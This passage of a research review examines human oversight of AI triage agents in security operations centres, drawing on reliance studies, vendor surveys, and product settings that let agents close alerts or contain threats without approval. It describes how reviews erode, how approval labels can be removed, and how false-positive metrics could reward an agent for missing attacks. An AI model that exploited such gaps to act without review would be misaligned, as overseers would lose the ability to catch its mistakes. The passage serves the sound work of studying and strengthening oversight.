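The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the agent's work. People spotted 39% of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a summary with citations, and 65% from a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the ranking is tentative. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A final design based on the checklist helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong.

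Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. This would be particularly useful in a SOC, where the summary "no suspicious logins found" looks the same whether the agent searched complete logs or logs from a system that had stopped recording logins.

Mistakes that cause no visible trouble are the hardest to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write small programs. Some programs had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and others had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

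A wrongly cleared alert in a SOC is comparable to a silent defect in the study. The results suggest that a SOC can't identify weak reviews by asking analysts how sure they are. Review time was a better sign, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Beginner programmers fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

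### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known remedy for over-reliance on AI is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which this worked more reliably than explaining the AI's reasoning. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

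*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), reports an experiment in which 150 members of the public reviewed three criminal cases, each with witness testimony and an AI's estimate of whether the defendant was guilty. In the third case, the estimate contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the estimate, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the estimate first.

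The researchers then showed the wrong estimate to the people who had judged first and let them confirm or change it. Only 43% finished with the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Radiographers showed a similar pattern in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Wrong AI feedback, shown after they had answered, lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and students' accuracy by 9.6.

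A SOC that adopts this remedy should therefore keep the analyst's first answer. Software can compare it with the agent's verdict and send disagreements to someone else, as in the worked example. If analysts can revise their answers after seeing the agent's verdict, much of the benefit may disappear.

Deciding first can also lower accuracy when the AI is right. In the two cases where Agudo and colleagues showed a correct estimate, 63% of people who saw it first got both right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a randomized trial with 70 physicians. Doctors scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they consulted an AI first and 82% when they consulted it second, but the difference was not significant. Their scores on final diagnoses and next steps were 8.9% better when they consulted the AI first.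 The AI alone did at least as well as the doctors, so an independent opinion had few mistakes to catch.

These results fit Microsoft's trial, where analysts who did not see the verdict caught more attacks but also wrongly flagged more harmless emails. Having analysts decide before they see the verdict makes sense when the agent is often wrong, or when its mistakes would do much more harm than the extra false alarms. It is well suited to a proposal to isolate a critical server, but not to cleared newsletters, except for a random sample used to measure the agent's recall.

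Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctors' answers seemed to influence the AI, even though it had instructions to analyze the case independently first. A SOC that wants two separate opinions has to hide the analyst's answer from the agent as well as the agent's answer from the analyst.

The remedy does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

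### Warnings, thresholds and planted errors

Some easier changes leave the agent's answer visible. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, told some students that an AI's medical suggestions were wrong 20% of the time and others that they were right 80% of the time. Students who heard about the errors were less likely to follow wrong suggestions, although the information was the same. Bono told analysts that verdicts of "harmless" were 95% correct. The analysts might have agreed with those verdicts less often if told that one in 20 was an attack. However, in another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who had a warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

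Another idea is to tell analysts how suspicious an alert must be before they escalate it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, calculate this threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake:

Threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, chance of being an attack. That includes an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless, which few people would escalate by instinct. The same formula gives a threshold of 20% for Bono's points system. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea only in simulations, with no analysts, so they could not show whether people would follow the recommendation. The recommendation also depends on accurate probabilities. An agent that is wrongly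 99% sure an alert is harmless would put the chance of an attack at 1%, well below the threshold.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers need regular reminders that the agent can fail. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw which of their first three programs were wrong, although practice may explain part of the increase. A visible failure also seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

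A SOC could test its own staff the same way, by slipping known attacks labeled harmless into the cleared cases and telling analysts afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into baggage scans. The planted cases would take up analysts' time, but the SOC would learn how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which it needs to know before deciding whether the review is worth paying for.

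## What security teams say they let agents do

In the most detailed survey of 2026, 57% of respondents said a person reviews every verdict their AI reaches before the case closes. In the same survey, 43% let the AI take at least some actions without approval, and none gave it full autonomy. Other surveys asked similar questions and got quite different answers. Security vendors sponsored most of these surveys.

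### Prophet Security's respondents

The detailed figures come from the same Prophet Security survey that found a median of 100 alerts a day. Prophet commissioned the survey and the firm ViB ran it, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Of the 250 respondents, 40% were running AI in their SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it, and 4% had ruled it out. Kohgadai, who directs product marketing at Prophet, wrote the summary.

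Besides the 57% who require a person to review every verdict, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 32% test verdicts against labeled data or staged attacks. Another 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process. These answers add up to more than 100%, so some teams combine methods. The answers about actions add up to exactly 100%:

| What the AI may do | Share of respondents |
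|---|---|
| Read and triage only | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions alone | 30% |
| Carry out low-risk and medium-risk actions alone | 13% |
| Act with full, unsupervised autonomy | 0% |

The 57% who review every verdict may not be the same people as the 57% who leave all actions to humans. A team can let an agent isolate a laptop immediately and still have an analyst check the verdict before closing the case.

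Teams short of analysts could save the most time by no longer reviewing the agent's verdicts, but Prophet's respondents kept that review as often as they kept approval of actions. One explanation is that many queues are small. At the median of 100 alerts a day and five minutes per verdict, reviewing everything takes a little over eight hours, or one person's shift. At the mean of 1,000 alerts it takes ten shifts, so a large team that reviews every verdict probably gives its agent only part of the queue. Kohgadai lists using AI on the whole queue as a habit of the teams with the largest gains, which implies that other teams don't do this.

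Many respondents also have good reason to keep checking the AI's work. Among those using AI, only 30% said its verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. Another 44% put the match at 70% to 89%, and 22% at 50% to 69%. At 80% agreement, a SOC with 100 alerts a day would get 20 verdicts that an experienced analyst would disagree with, and without review all 20 would stand. The agreement rate doesn't show how many of those would be false alarms and how many would be missed attacks.

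Kohgadai does not say whether the figures on review and autonomy cover all 250 respondents or only the 40% already running AI. If only AI users answered, the sample is about 100 people, and the 57% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If everyone answered, some respondents had not yet deployed an agent and were describing what they would allow one to do.

The most common reasons respondents gave for adopting AI were responding faster (73%) and detecting more (71%). Staffing reasons were less common, including doing more with the same team (56%) and reducing burnout and turnover (37%). Replacing an outside monitoring service came last, at 20%.

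Most respondents don't expect AI to shrink their teams, either. In the survey, 57% expected it to change roles without changing headcount, and 9% expected headcount to grow. The remaining third or so expected a smaller SOC or gave some other answer. Prophet's chief executive, Kamal Shah, told Expert Insights that the most successful organizations aren't replacing analysts. Shah has a commercial reason to reassure analysts, but the survey answers are consistent with his claim.

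If headcount stays the same and each investigation takes less time, a SOC has more hours for review. Respondents plan to spend those hours on threat hunting, improving detection rules and responding to incidents. So even in a team that isn't losing anyone, review competes for time with work that analysts probably find more interesting.

### The SANS survey

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT practitioners and, separately, 57 senior leaders. The share using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. The most common use was investigating incidents, at 47%, and 39% used AI for automated incident response.

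Asked how mature their deployment was, 7% of practitioners at organizations already using AI (about 29 people) chose "fully autonomous", which the question defined as AI operating with very little oversight. Another 27% chose mature production, and over half said they were experimenting with AI or had deployed it in a nonessential role.

In 2026, 63% of these teams reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. They most often described false positives, trouble recognizing new kinds of attack, and confident but wrong answers. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, and 22% said it had happened more than ten times. One respondent compared the AI to a "digital intern" whose work the team checks.

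The true number of wrong answers is probably higher, because respondents could report only the ones they noticed. Some of the 32% who said AI had never misled them may have an excellent tool, while others may not be checking its answers. Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, attributes the rise in reported shortcomings to teams finally using AI at a large enough scale to see its weaknesses.

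Bromiley also asked which decisions practitioners would trust AI to make without a person. Of the respondents, 49% were confident in its classification of threats, 37% in its incident response, and 30% in its ability to confirm that a threat is real. It is odd that more of them trusted AI to respond to threats than to confirm them, because a response without a person depends on that confirmation. Some may have been thinking of threats that an analyst had already confirmed.

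### Measuring time saved but not attacks missed

In the SANS survey, 45% of practitioners track the time and cost that AI saves by reducing manual work, but only 25% track recall. At least 20% therefore track savings without tracking recall.

This combination makes human review look like a waste of analysts' time. Suppose an agent clears 1,000 alerts a day, an analyst spends two minutes checking each one, and the checks catch one attack a month that the agent missed. Dropping the checks saves about 1,000 hours a month. Cases close faster, and fewer false positives reach analysts, a measure that 41% of teams track. None of these figures would show the missed attack. The team would find out about it only if it also measured recall or if the attack did enough damage for someone to notice.

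Prophet's respondents use measures with the same bias. Of them, 61% judge an AI analyst by its response time, 52% by round-the-clock coverage, 46% by the false positives that reach human reviewers and 41% by investigation time. An approval step lengthens the response every time, even when the approver prevents a mistake. None of these four measures counts missed attacks.

Time is easy to measure because the software records it, but measuring recall requires staged attacks or checks on a sample of cleared cases. In the SANS survey, 49% of teams review incidents afterwards, which covers only attacks that somebody discovered. Another 41% run AI alongside their older systems and compare the results, which can reveal attacks that the AI missed.

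A team that stops reviewing an agent's decisions also loses much of the evidence that would show whether stopping was a mistake. When analysts check cases the agent has cleared and disagree with its decision, they create a record of its errors. Without those checks, reported errors fall, and a manager could easily conclude that the agent has improved.

### What practitioners worry about

Practitioners described the same danger in interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Researchers spoke with 25 people from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three people who stage attacks to test defenses. In each interview, which took about 80 minutes, the participant drew their ideal workflow and then argued against it.

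The researchers asked participants to rate five risks of using language models: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of private data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all interviews, mainly because it leads to missed attacks. Most participants wanted AI to assist analysts and a person to verify its output before it takes effect. A few admitted that they don't always verify it themselves.

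One SOC manager predicted that review could disappear without anyone deciding to end it. People get used to a tool that works, the manager said, and "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier." They keep skipping it until the model is making more of the decisions and nobody has noticed. The study did not observe this happening, but the prediction fits the admissions of skipped checks. The official approval policy would remain unchanged.

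Participants said analysts over-rely on the tool because of time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise, growing familiarity with it and persuasive explanations. They also thought analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. Time pressure and fatigue are worse on short-staffed teams, so a shortage can weaken review even where management keeps every approval step. Those steps may then be worth less than their cost suggests.

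Participants disagreed more about automated actions. One analyst thought a delayed response was riskier than a mistaken one, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a language model to automate parts of incident response, such as triaging alerts about an account that logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

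The SOC manager who worried about skipped reviews gave an example of a mistake an approver could catch. A language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large, encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. An agent with permission to block suspicious transfers could have stopped the backups.

Participants recommended more safeguards than they used. Almost all suggested giving the model access to the SOC's own records to reduce errors, but only one reported doing so. Many wanted clear policies, yet one security chief said employees forward data to private email accounts to get around the company's rules on ChatGPT.

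The interviews have limits too. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe. The researchers' list of risks included over-reliance, which may have made it seem more important. The discussions used general chatbots as their reference point, and the earliest took place almost two years ago. Doubts about what the models can do may therefore be out of date, but the causes of over-reliance have more to do with people and workloads.

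### Why the numbers disagree

Surveys use "autonomous" for different jobs. According to *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), Dropzone AI reported in November 2026 that 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations. An agent can investigate alone without closing a case or disconnecting anything, so this figure is weak evidence about approval. The share using AI for automated incident response in the SANS survey is also 39%, but the two figures are unrelated.

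Tines, which sells automation software, surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners. *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), an article Tines wrote and paid for in Cybersecurity Dive, reports that 64% used AI to detect threats and 26% used it to contain them. Only 9% described their AI as heavily integrated and able to act on some decisions.

| Source | What respondents reported | Share | What it shows about approval |
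|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, on Dropzone's survey | AI used for autonomous investigations | 39% | Nothing about actions |
| Bromiley | AI used for automated incident response | 39% | Little, as a person may still approve each response |
| Cybersecurity Dive, on Tines's survey | AI used for containment | 26% | Little, for the same reason |
| Kohgadai | AI carries out at least low-risk actions alone | 43% | Approval is gone for some actions |
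| Cybersecurity Dive, on Tines's survey | AI heavily integrated, with autonomy on some decisions | 9% | Approval is gone for some decisions |
| Bromiley | "Fully autonomous", with very little oversight | 7% | Approval is mostly gone |
| Kohgadai | Full, unsupervised autonomy | 0% | Approval is gone for everything |

The gap between 43% and 9% is the hardest to explain, since both figures describe AI that acts alone. Tines combined how much a team uses AI and whether the AI acts alone in one answer. A team that lets an agent lock accounts but otherwise uses little AI would count toward Prophet's 43% but not Tines's 9%. Prophet's category of "low-risk actions" may also include harmless steps such as adding a note to a case. Tines had 70 respondents, so its 9% represents about six people, and it warns that the results describe only those who answered.

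The difference between 7% and 0% may come from wording. Someone whose agent runs overnight and whose team reads a report each morning could truthfully choose "very little oversight" and reject "unsupervised".

Unanswered approval requests are another unclear case. In an example from Tines, an agent asks to disable an account used to process payments. The agent may be right about the attack, but disabling the account could stop customers from paying. Tines advises teams to agree in advance on what happens if the approver is unavailable, so that silence isn't treated as approval. A team whose agent goes ahead after 15 minutes without an answer could say either that it requires approval or that it lets the agent act alone.

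Some surveys count threats instead of organizations. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the share of threats that people must resolve manually, which can stay high even if most teams have automated a few simple responses.

Survey answers also depend on what the sponsor asks about. Rapid7, which sells security monitoring, commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 500 security professionals. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) says 97% reported positive outcomes and 95% said AI helps with staffing shortages. The SANS survey, in which 63% reported significant shortcomings, also had vendor sponsors, and SANS (2026) lists 14, including Microsoft and Google. One team can report both good outcomes and significant shortcomings, so the two results are compatible. But a buyer who saw only Rapid7's figures would have less reason to keep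 reviewers. The Ponemon survey for Crogl asked more directly, and CIO Dive reports that 62% of organizations had adopted some AI and only 44% called the technology effective on its own.

The Prophet and SANS surveys may also be less independent than they look. The SANS report lists Bromiley's employer as Prophet Security, while SANS's web page for the report lists it as LimaCharlie, another security company.

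Answers also depend on the respondent's job. In response to the same question in the SANS survey, 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners said their organization had a formal program for managing AI risk. Leaders may know of policies that nobody on the team follows. They may also know less about how much the team depends on AI, since 11% of practitioners called their AI deployment mission-critical and only one leader did. Only 10% of the practitioners were SOC analysts, the people most likely to know whether anyone reads the evidence before clicking "approve".

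### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The 2025 surveys offer only a weak baseline. SANS (2025) found that 33% used AI to investigate incidents and 26% used it to respond to them. The 2026 figures of 47% and 39% suggest that AI use has grown for both tasks. Swimlane, which sells security automation, summarized the 2025 survey in *A CISOs Guide to Navigate AI’s Security Impact*. The guide says teams then used AI mainly for support work, such as adding context to alerts, rather than for autonomous action.

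How much individual teams changed depends on whether the percentages cover all respondents or only AI users. If they cover all respondents, about half of the organizations using AI used it for response in both years (26% out of 50% in 2025 and 39% out of 78% in 2026), so the growth came from more organizations adopting AI. If they cover only AI users, the share of all organizations using AI for response more than doubled, from 13% to about 30%. In either case, the percentages don't show whether a person approved the responses.

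The mix of respondents also changed. Technology companies rose from 15% of the SANS sample in 2025 to 24% in 2026, while government fell from 14% to 8%. Technology companies probably adopt AI sooner, so part of the increase may come from the change in respondents. Reported use of AI for anomaly detection fell from 53% to 39% over the same year, which is hard to believe and suggests that the question or the sample changed.

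Prophet's 2025 and 2026 surveys are just as hard to compare. According to AppSec Adventures' *The State of AI in the SOC 2025* (2025), over half of the 2025 respondents already used AI copilots in production, but only 40% of the 2026 respondents ran AI in their SOC. Adoption is unlikely to have fallen, so the two surveys probably asked about different things. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) reported that AI was expected to handle about 60% of SOC work within three years, but it gave no approval figures to compare with those for 2026.

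Oversight of AI vendors does seem to have weakened. Among organizations in the SANS survey, the share that trust vendors to manage their own AI risks without an audit rose from 27% to 47% in a year. The share that said they assess the AI risks of outside suppliers also rose, from 57% to 69%, but Bromiley suspects that many of these assessments are just forms to fill in. These figures concern checks on suppliers, not approval of an agent's actions, but a SOC that neither audits its vendor nor measures recall has little besides its analysts' reviews to catch the agent's mistakes.

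In Tines's survey, 91% of respondents planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. Such plans are often delayed, and "more autonomy" could mean letting an agent investigate alerts alone, which wouldn't remove any approval step. So the surveys suggest that teams will require less human approval, but they don't measure whether teams already do.

### What answers to a survey leave out

Respondents who say that a person reviews every verdict are usually describing a rule, and their answer doesn't show how long the reviews take or how often the reviewer overrules the agent. *SENTINEL-RL* reports a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to approval, and those approvals would count as human approval in any of these surveys.

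People also tend to describe their work as more careful than it is. The interview study warns that some participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check AI output, even though the researchers promised anonymity and said they would not evaluate participants' security practices. Respondents to a vendor's survey may feel similar pressure to appear careful, and managers may not know about skipped checks.

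Records of what people did are more reliable. The interview study describes earlier research by Singh and colleagues, who examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in one SOC asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at, such as what a command does, and seldom handed over high-stakes decisions. This supports the claim that people were still making the decisions, at least in that SOC and with a chat assistant that could not take actions itself.

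A SOC could collect similar evidence about its own agent from the approval log, which would show how long each request stayed open, whether the approver looked at the evidence behind it and how many requests they refused. If an approver has accepted 1,000 requests in a row, either the agent is very good or the approver has stopped reading. The SOC could find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong requests and checking whether the approver refuses them.

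## How products and organizations have moved approval steps

Product settings are firmer evidence than survey answers because they determine what an agent does when nobody intervenes. The main products tend to remove human approval in the same order. At first, the agent drafts and a person does the rest. Then the agent closes cases it judges harmless and begins taking reversible actions without approval. Later, people approve only exceptions, and eventually they only check a sample of finished cases. This order comes from comparing products, not from following one organization over time, and some products start partway through.

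### The agent drafts and a person acts

The triage agent in Splunk's SOC software investigates alerts as they arrive and gives analysts a verdict, the reasons for it and recommended next steps before anyone opens the alert. Splunk intends it for teams that lack the time or resources to automate every type of detection. The agent does not run until the customer turns it on, according to Splunk's *Turn on or turn off the Triage agent*.

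According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, its agents also take no response actions by default, and the prebuilt ones only produce information, summaries and recommendations. Customers can set each workflow anywhere from human approval to fully autonomous execution. But when CrowdStrike launched its triage agent in February 2025, it advertised that the agent closed low-risk alerts with over 98% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with CrowdStrike's own analysts, and high agreement is easy to achieve when nearly all alerts are harmless.

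Analysts can come to trust an agent that only drafts work for them. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students spent six months inside the SOC of a multinational company. They worked with 18 participants to build language-model tools for writing database queries, tracing the causes of incidents and listing the company's computers. The staff were skeptical at first but kept using the tools after several rounds of changes. A SOC could easily treat that trust as a reason to let an agent act alone, although the analysts had gained it on tasks where they still made the decisions.

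### Harmless verdicts close automatically

Microsoft introduced its phishing agent in March 2025 without a drafting stage, and the agent resolved false positives itself from the start. Microsoft has since renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts. Customers can turn the agent on or off for each type of alert, but Microsoft's guide describes no option to hold a verdict that an alert is harmless until an analyst confirms it.

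Mistakes on the new alert types can do more harm. One type warns that an intruder has taken over an account by trying common passwords against many users. Wrongly closing that alert could leave the intruder inside the company, whereas a wrongly closed phishing report may concern an email that nobody clicked. Analysts can teach the agent about their organization only through feedback on its email verdicts. If it misjudges an identity alert, they can correct that case but cannot yet teach it to handle later ones differently.

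Microsoft has a built-in rule that automatically resolves alerts about emails that employees report, and customers must turn it off before the agent can triage those alerts. Where that rule was on, the agent may have added a check rather than replaced a person.

Google leaves the decision to close cases to the customer. Its agent starts investigating supported alerts automatically once the customer has opted in, by default five minutes after each alert. Google then gives an example of how to use the verdicts in a playbook:

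- If the agent is highly confident that the alert is a false positive, the playbook closes it.
- If the agent is less confident that the alert is a false positive, an analyst reviews it.
- If the agent calls the alert a true positive, the playbook moves on to steps such as isolating the computer or blocking the user.

The example sets no confidence requirement for true positives. If a customer copied it without adding an approval step, people would check low-confidence verdicts that an alert was harmless, but the software would isolate computers on low-confidence verdicts that an alert was malicious. This protects against missed attacks but not against needless disruption.

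Google's agent also ends its investigation early if it finds high-confidence signs that the activity is harmless. This saves time, but it means the agent does the least investigation on the alerts most likely to close without a human reading them.

UnderDefense has taken auto-closure much further in the monitoring service it sells. Its agent closes at least 95% of investigations as false positives, and a person reviews the rest. The company says its AI collects context while people decide, but the agent makes the final decision in the investigations it closes.

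### Reversible actions run without consent

In June 2026, SentinelOne released to all its customers a feature that investigates alerts as soon as its software flags them as critical and malicious. According to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026), the agent reaches a verdict and then moves to shut the threat down, while analysts can watch and step in. SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC* describes a more cautious approach, in which customers can choose between responses that an analyst starts with one click and responses that run automatically under a policy the customer has set. Supervision is therefore in-the-loop for some customers and on-the-loop for others under the same product name.

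Blackpoint Cyber sells security monitoring through managed service providers, the companies that run computer systems for smaller businesses. In July 2026 it released an agent that, when its confidence is high enough, suspends the account under attack, forces a password reset and ends any active sessions. The agent sends less certain cases to an analyst. Blackpoint's *The Clock Is Ticking* puts the average containment time at under two minutes and the fastest at 21 seconds. Blackpoint's analysts set the limits on what the agent may do, and the announcement mentions no setting that would let a customer require approval.

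UnderDefense's *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), published four days earlier, gives the opposite advice. It recommends sorting actions by whether they can be undone and lists account suspension and credential resets among five kinds of action that should always require human approval.

The two companies partly disagree about what "reversible" means. An administrator can restore a suspended account in minutes, but not the hours an employee lost while locked out. UnderDefense would let an agent add a firewall rule with only a notification, although a bad rule can cut off an entire office until somebody removes it. The cost of a mistake was a better guide than severity in the earlier cost examples, and it is also a better guide than reversibility alone.

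### People approve exceptions, then check samples

Palo Alto Networks marks some actions in its SOC software as sensitive. Its *Agentic Assistant security* says these actions require explicit approval and "are never run automatically." But its *Manage agents* says a user can mark an action as non-sensitive from a menu. The approval requirement applies only while an action is labeled sensitive, so a buyer should ask how many actions have the label and who can remove it.

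Sophos, a British security company, lets software choose most of the cases that analysts review in its monitoring service. Its triage agent assigns each case a severity, which determines whether an analyst needs to review it. If the agent underrates a serious attack, analysts may never see the case.

Checking samples is the least developed stage. UnderDefense recommends promoting an agent like a new employee, from small tasks to investigations that people review in full, and then to work they only spot-check. An administrator has to approve each promotion, which is a useful safeguard. But the promotions depend on the agent's false-positive performance, and an agent can raise fewer false alarms by calling more alerts harmless. A SOC that followed this advice could therefore reward an agent for missing attacks.

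Microsoft's agent tags the incidents it handles, so an analyst could pick closed cases to check, but the guide describes no tool for drawing a random sample. The agent's performance page reports daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used, none of which would reveal a missed attack.

### Who controls the settings

| Agent | What it does without approval by default | Who can change this |
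|---|---|---|
| Splunk | Nothing until the customer turns it on; then it investigates and recommends | Someone whose role can edit AI settings |
| CrowdStrike | Produces information and recommendations | An authorized member of the security team |
| SentinelOne | Nothing until the customer activates it; then it investigates critical alerts | An administrator |
| Google Cloud | Investigates supported alerts once the customer opts in | An administrator |
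| Palo Alto Networks | Runs actions that do not carry the "sensitive" label | Users whose role lets them manage actions |
| Microsoft | Closes alerts it judges to be false alarms, once an administrator sets it up | A Security Administrator |
| Blackpoint Cyber | Suspends accounts, resets passwords and ends sessions when confidence is high | Blackpoint's own analysts |

Most of the vendors that sell software for a customer's own SOC leave containment off until the customer configures it. The company that acts by default, Blackpoint, is a monitoring provider whose own analysts run the service. The difference makes sense, because a software vendor doesn't know which of a customer's servers matter and would not want the blame for isolating one. In many organizations, one administrator can therefore remove the approval step by changing a setting.

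People can sometimes change what an agent does without permission to change its settings. In Microsoft's product, an analyst with the same permissions as the agent can teach it that a certain kind of email is legitimate, but only a Security Administrator can reject that lesson afterwards. More people can therefore teach the agent than can undo what it learned, whether a lesson makes it too lenient or too strict.

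Software flaws can also let users bypass these controls. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* describes a vulnerability, published in August 2026, that let users who could write detection rules also trigger response actions without the usual privileges. The vendor has released a fix, and there is no record of an attacker exploiting the vulnerability.

### What vendors announced and what they shipped

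Vectra AI also compares what one vendor announced with what customers could use. It doesn't name the vendor, but the dates and details match Google's. In April 2025, the vendor announced nine categories of agent, from triage and response to threat hunting. In August 2026, its trial included only the triage and investigation agent, limited to five automatic and five manual investigations an hour.

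At its limit of five automatic investigations an hour, Google's agent can investigate 120 alerts a day. That would be enough for the median organization in Prophet Security's survey, which gets 100 alerts a day, if the alerts arrived evenly. It would cover less than 3% of the 4,500 alerts a day in Fuchs's example. The agent has no queue and does not automatically investigate alerts beyond its limit, so if 50 arrived in an hour, people would have to investigate the other 45 or they would go uninvestigated. An active attack is one of the likelier causes of such a burst.

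The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Vectra acknowledges that the trial terms don't describe everything the vendor offers and that other agents were available in preview. TechInformed reports that Google's triage agent is generally available and had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026. That is roughly what 11 organizations would receive in a year, based on The Hacker News's average of about 450,000 each. Vectra also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that such agents had reached only 1% to 5% of their potential market.

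This vendor's announcements are therefore a poor guide to how much human approval has disappeared. The triage agent could gather evidence so that people didn't have to, and a playbook could remove their review of the verdict, but a customer still had to build that playbook.

### Organizations that cut an approval step

Sophos is the clearest case of a company that made the shortage argument and acted on it. Its monitoring service handles attacks for 40,000 customers, and Sophos (2026) reported that AI closed 52% of the service's cases over twelve months without human intervention. In the announcement, which TechIntelPro's *Sophos Agentic SOC Compresses Threat Response to 89 Seconds* (2026) carries in full, Sophos cites an imbalance between the demand for security and the available expertise, as well as the speed of attackers.

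Sophos still requires human approval for high-stakes decisions, and analysts adjust the limits within which the AI may close cases. The company says AI now handles the work that used to fill Tier 1 analysts' time and much of Tier 2's, so people can move to threat hunting and advising customers.

The announcement gives no staff numbers from before or after the change, but Sophos's customer growth allows a rough estimate of the effect on workload. Customer numbers rose 39% in a year. If each customer produced as many cases as before, and AI had closed none of them the year before, people would now handle 1.39 × 0.48, or about 67%, of their earlier caseload. Sophos could then have taken on all its new customers without hiring anyone. AI probably closed some cases before that year, so the actual saving would be smaller.

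The results Sophos reports are also selective. Its figure of 89 seconds from the start of a case to an automated response covers only cases the AI has authority to resolve, which are presumably the simpler ones. Sophos gives no rate of wrongly closed cases, so a customer cannot tell whether the faster responses lead to more missed attacks. *Does Sophos' Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists the governance of AI autonomy among its open questions.

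Blackpoint gives speed as its main reason for letting the agent act alone, but it also tells its partners that they won't have to hire staff every time they add clients. Before the agent acted alone, Blackpoint ran it alongside human analysts until its recommendations consistently matched theirs. The company doesn't say how long this took or how close the match had to be. Its two announcements, both dated July 8, give different figures for the agent's training. One describes millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, and the other nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

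Blackpoint would not have needed many people to handle approvals. The company says it disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes on average in 2025, or about 80 a day. At five minutes each, approving every disruption would take less than seven hours a day across all its customers, in a SOC that already runs around the clock. False alarms would add to this, but the time attackers gain while a request waits is still a much better reason for Blackpoint's decision than a shortage of analysts.

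Elastic, which promises customers that people approve every significant response, has cut an approval step in its own SOC. It first raised the accuracy of its agents' verdicts from 60% to 92% without changing the model. It did this by giving the agents more context, including the investigation guide for each detection rule and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. Analysts could then clear most alerts with one click in Slack. According to Maggie Musquez, a security automation engineer at Elastic, the team later decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own after measuring its accuracy at each confidence level. Musquez also published the query for this check so that other teams can run it on their own cases.

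This is the most careful of the three cases, because Elastic measured the agent's mistakes before removing any review and then removed only a small part of it. Its weak point is that analysts can approve a closure with a single click. If they do so without reading the evidence, the agents will later use those closures as precedents, and an early mistake could make the next one more likely. Accuracy scores based on the same clicks would not show the problem.

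The vendor Dropzone AI describes an unnamed European monitoring provider whose analysts came to act on the agent's conclusions without redoing the work, a change Dropzone calls a move "from evaluation to reliance." According to Dropzone, as its analysts checked less, the provider took on more customers without a proportional increase in staff and improved its profit margins.

### Has anyone restored approval?

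None of these announcements or product guides describes an organization that restored an approval step after an agent's mistake. The nearest example is a large online platform's team, which spoke at Black Hat in August 2026. According to Vectra, the team said it had "abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy" in favor of software that limits what an agent can do at each step. The quotation does not mention an error or a return to human approval.

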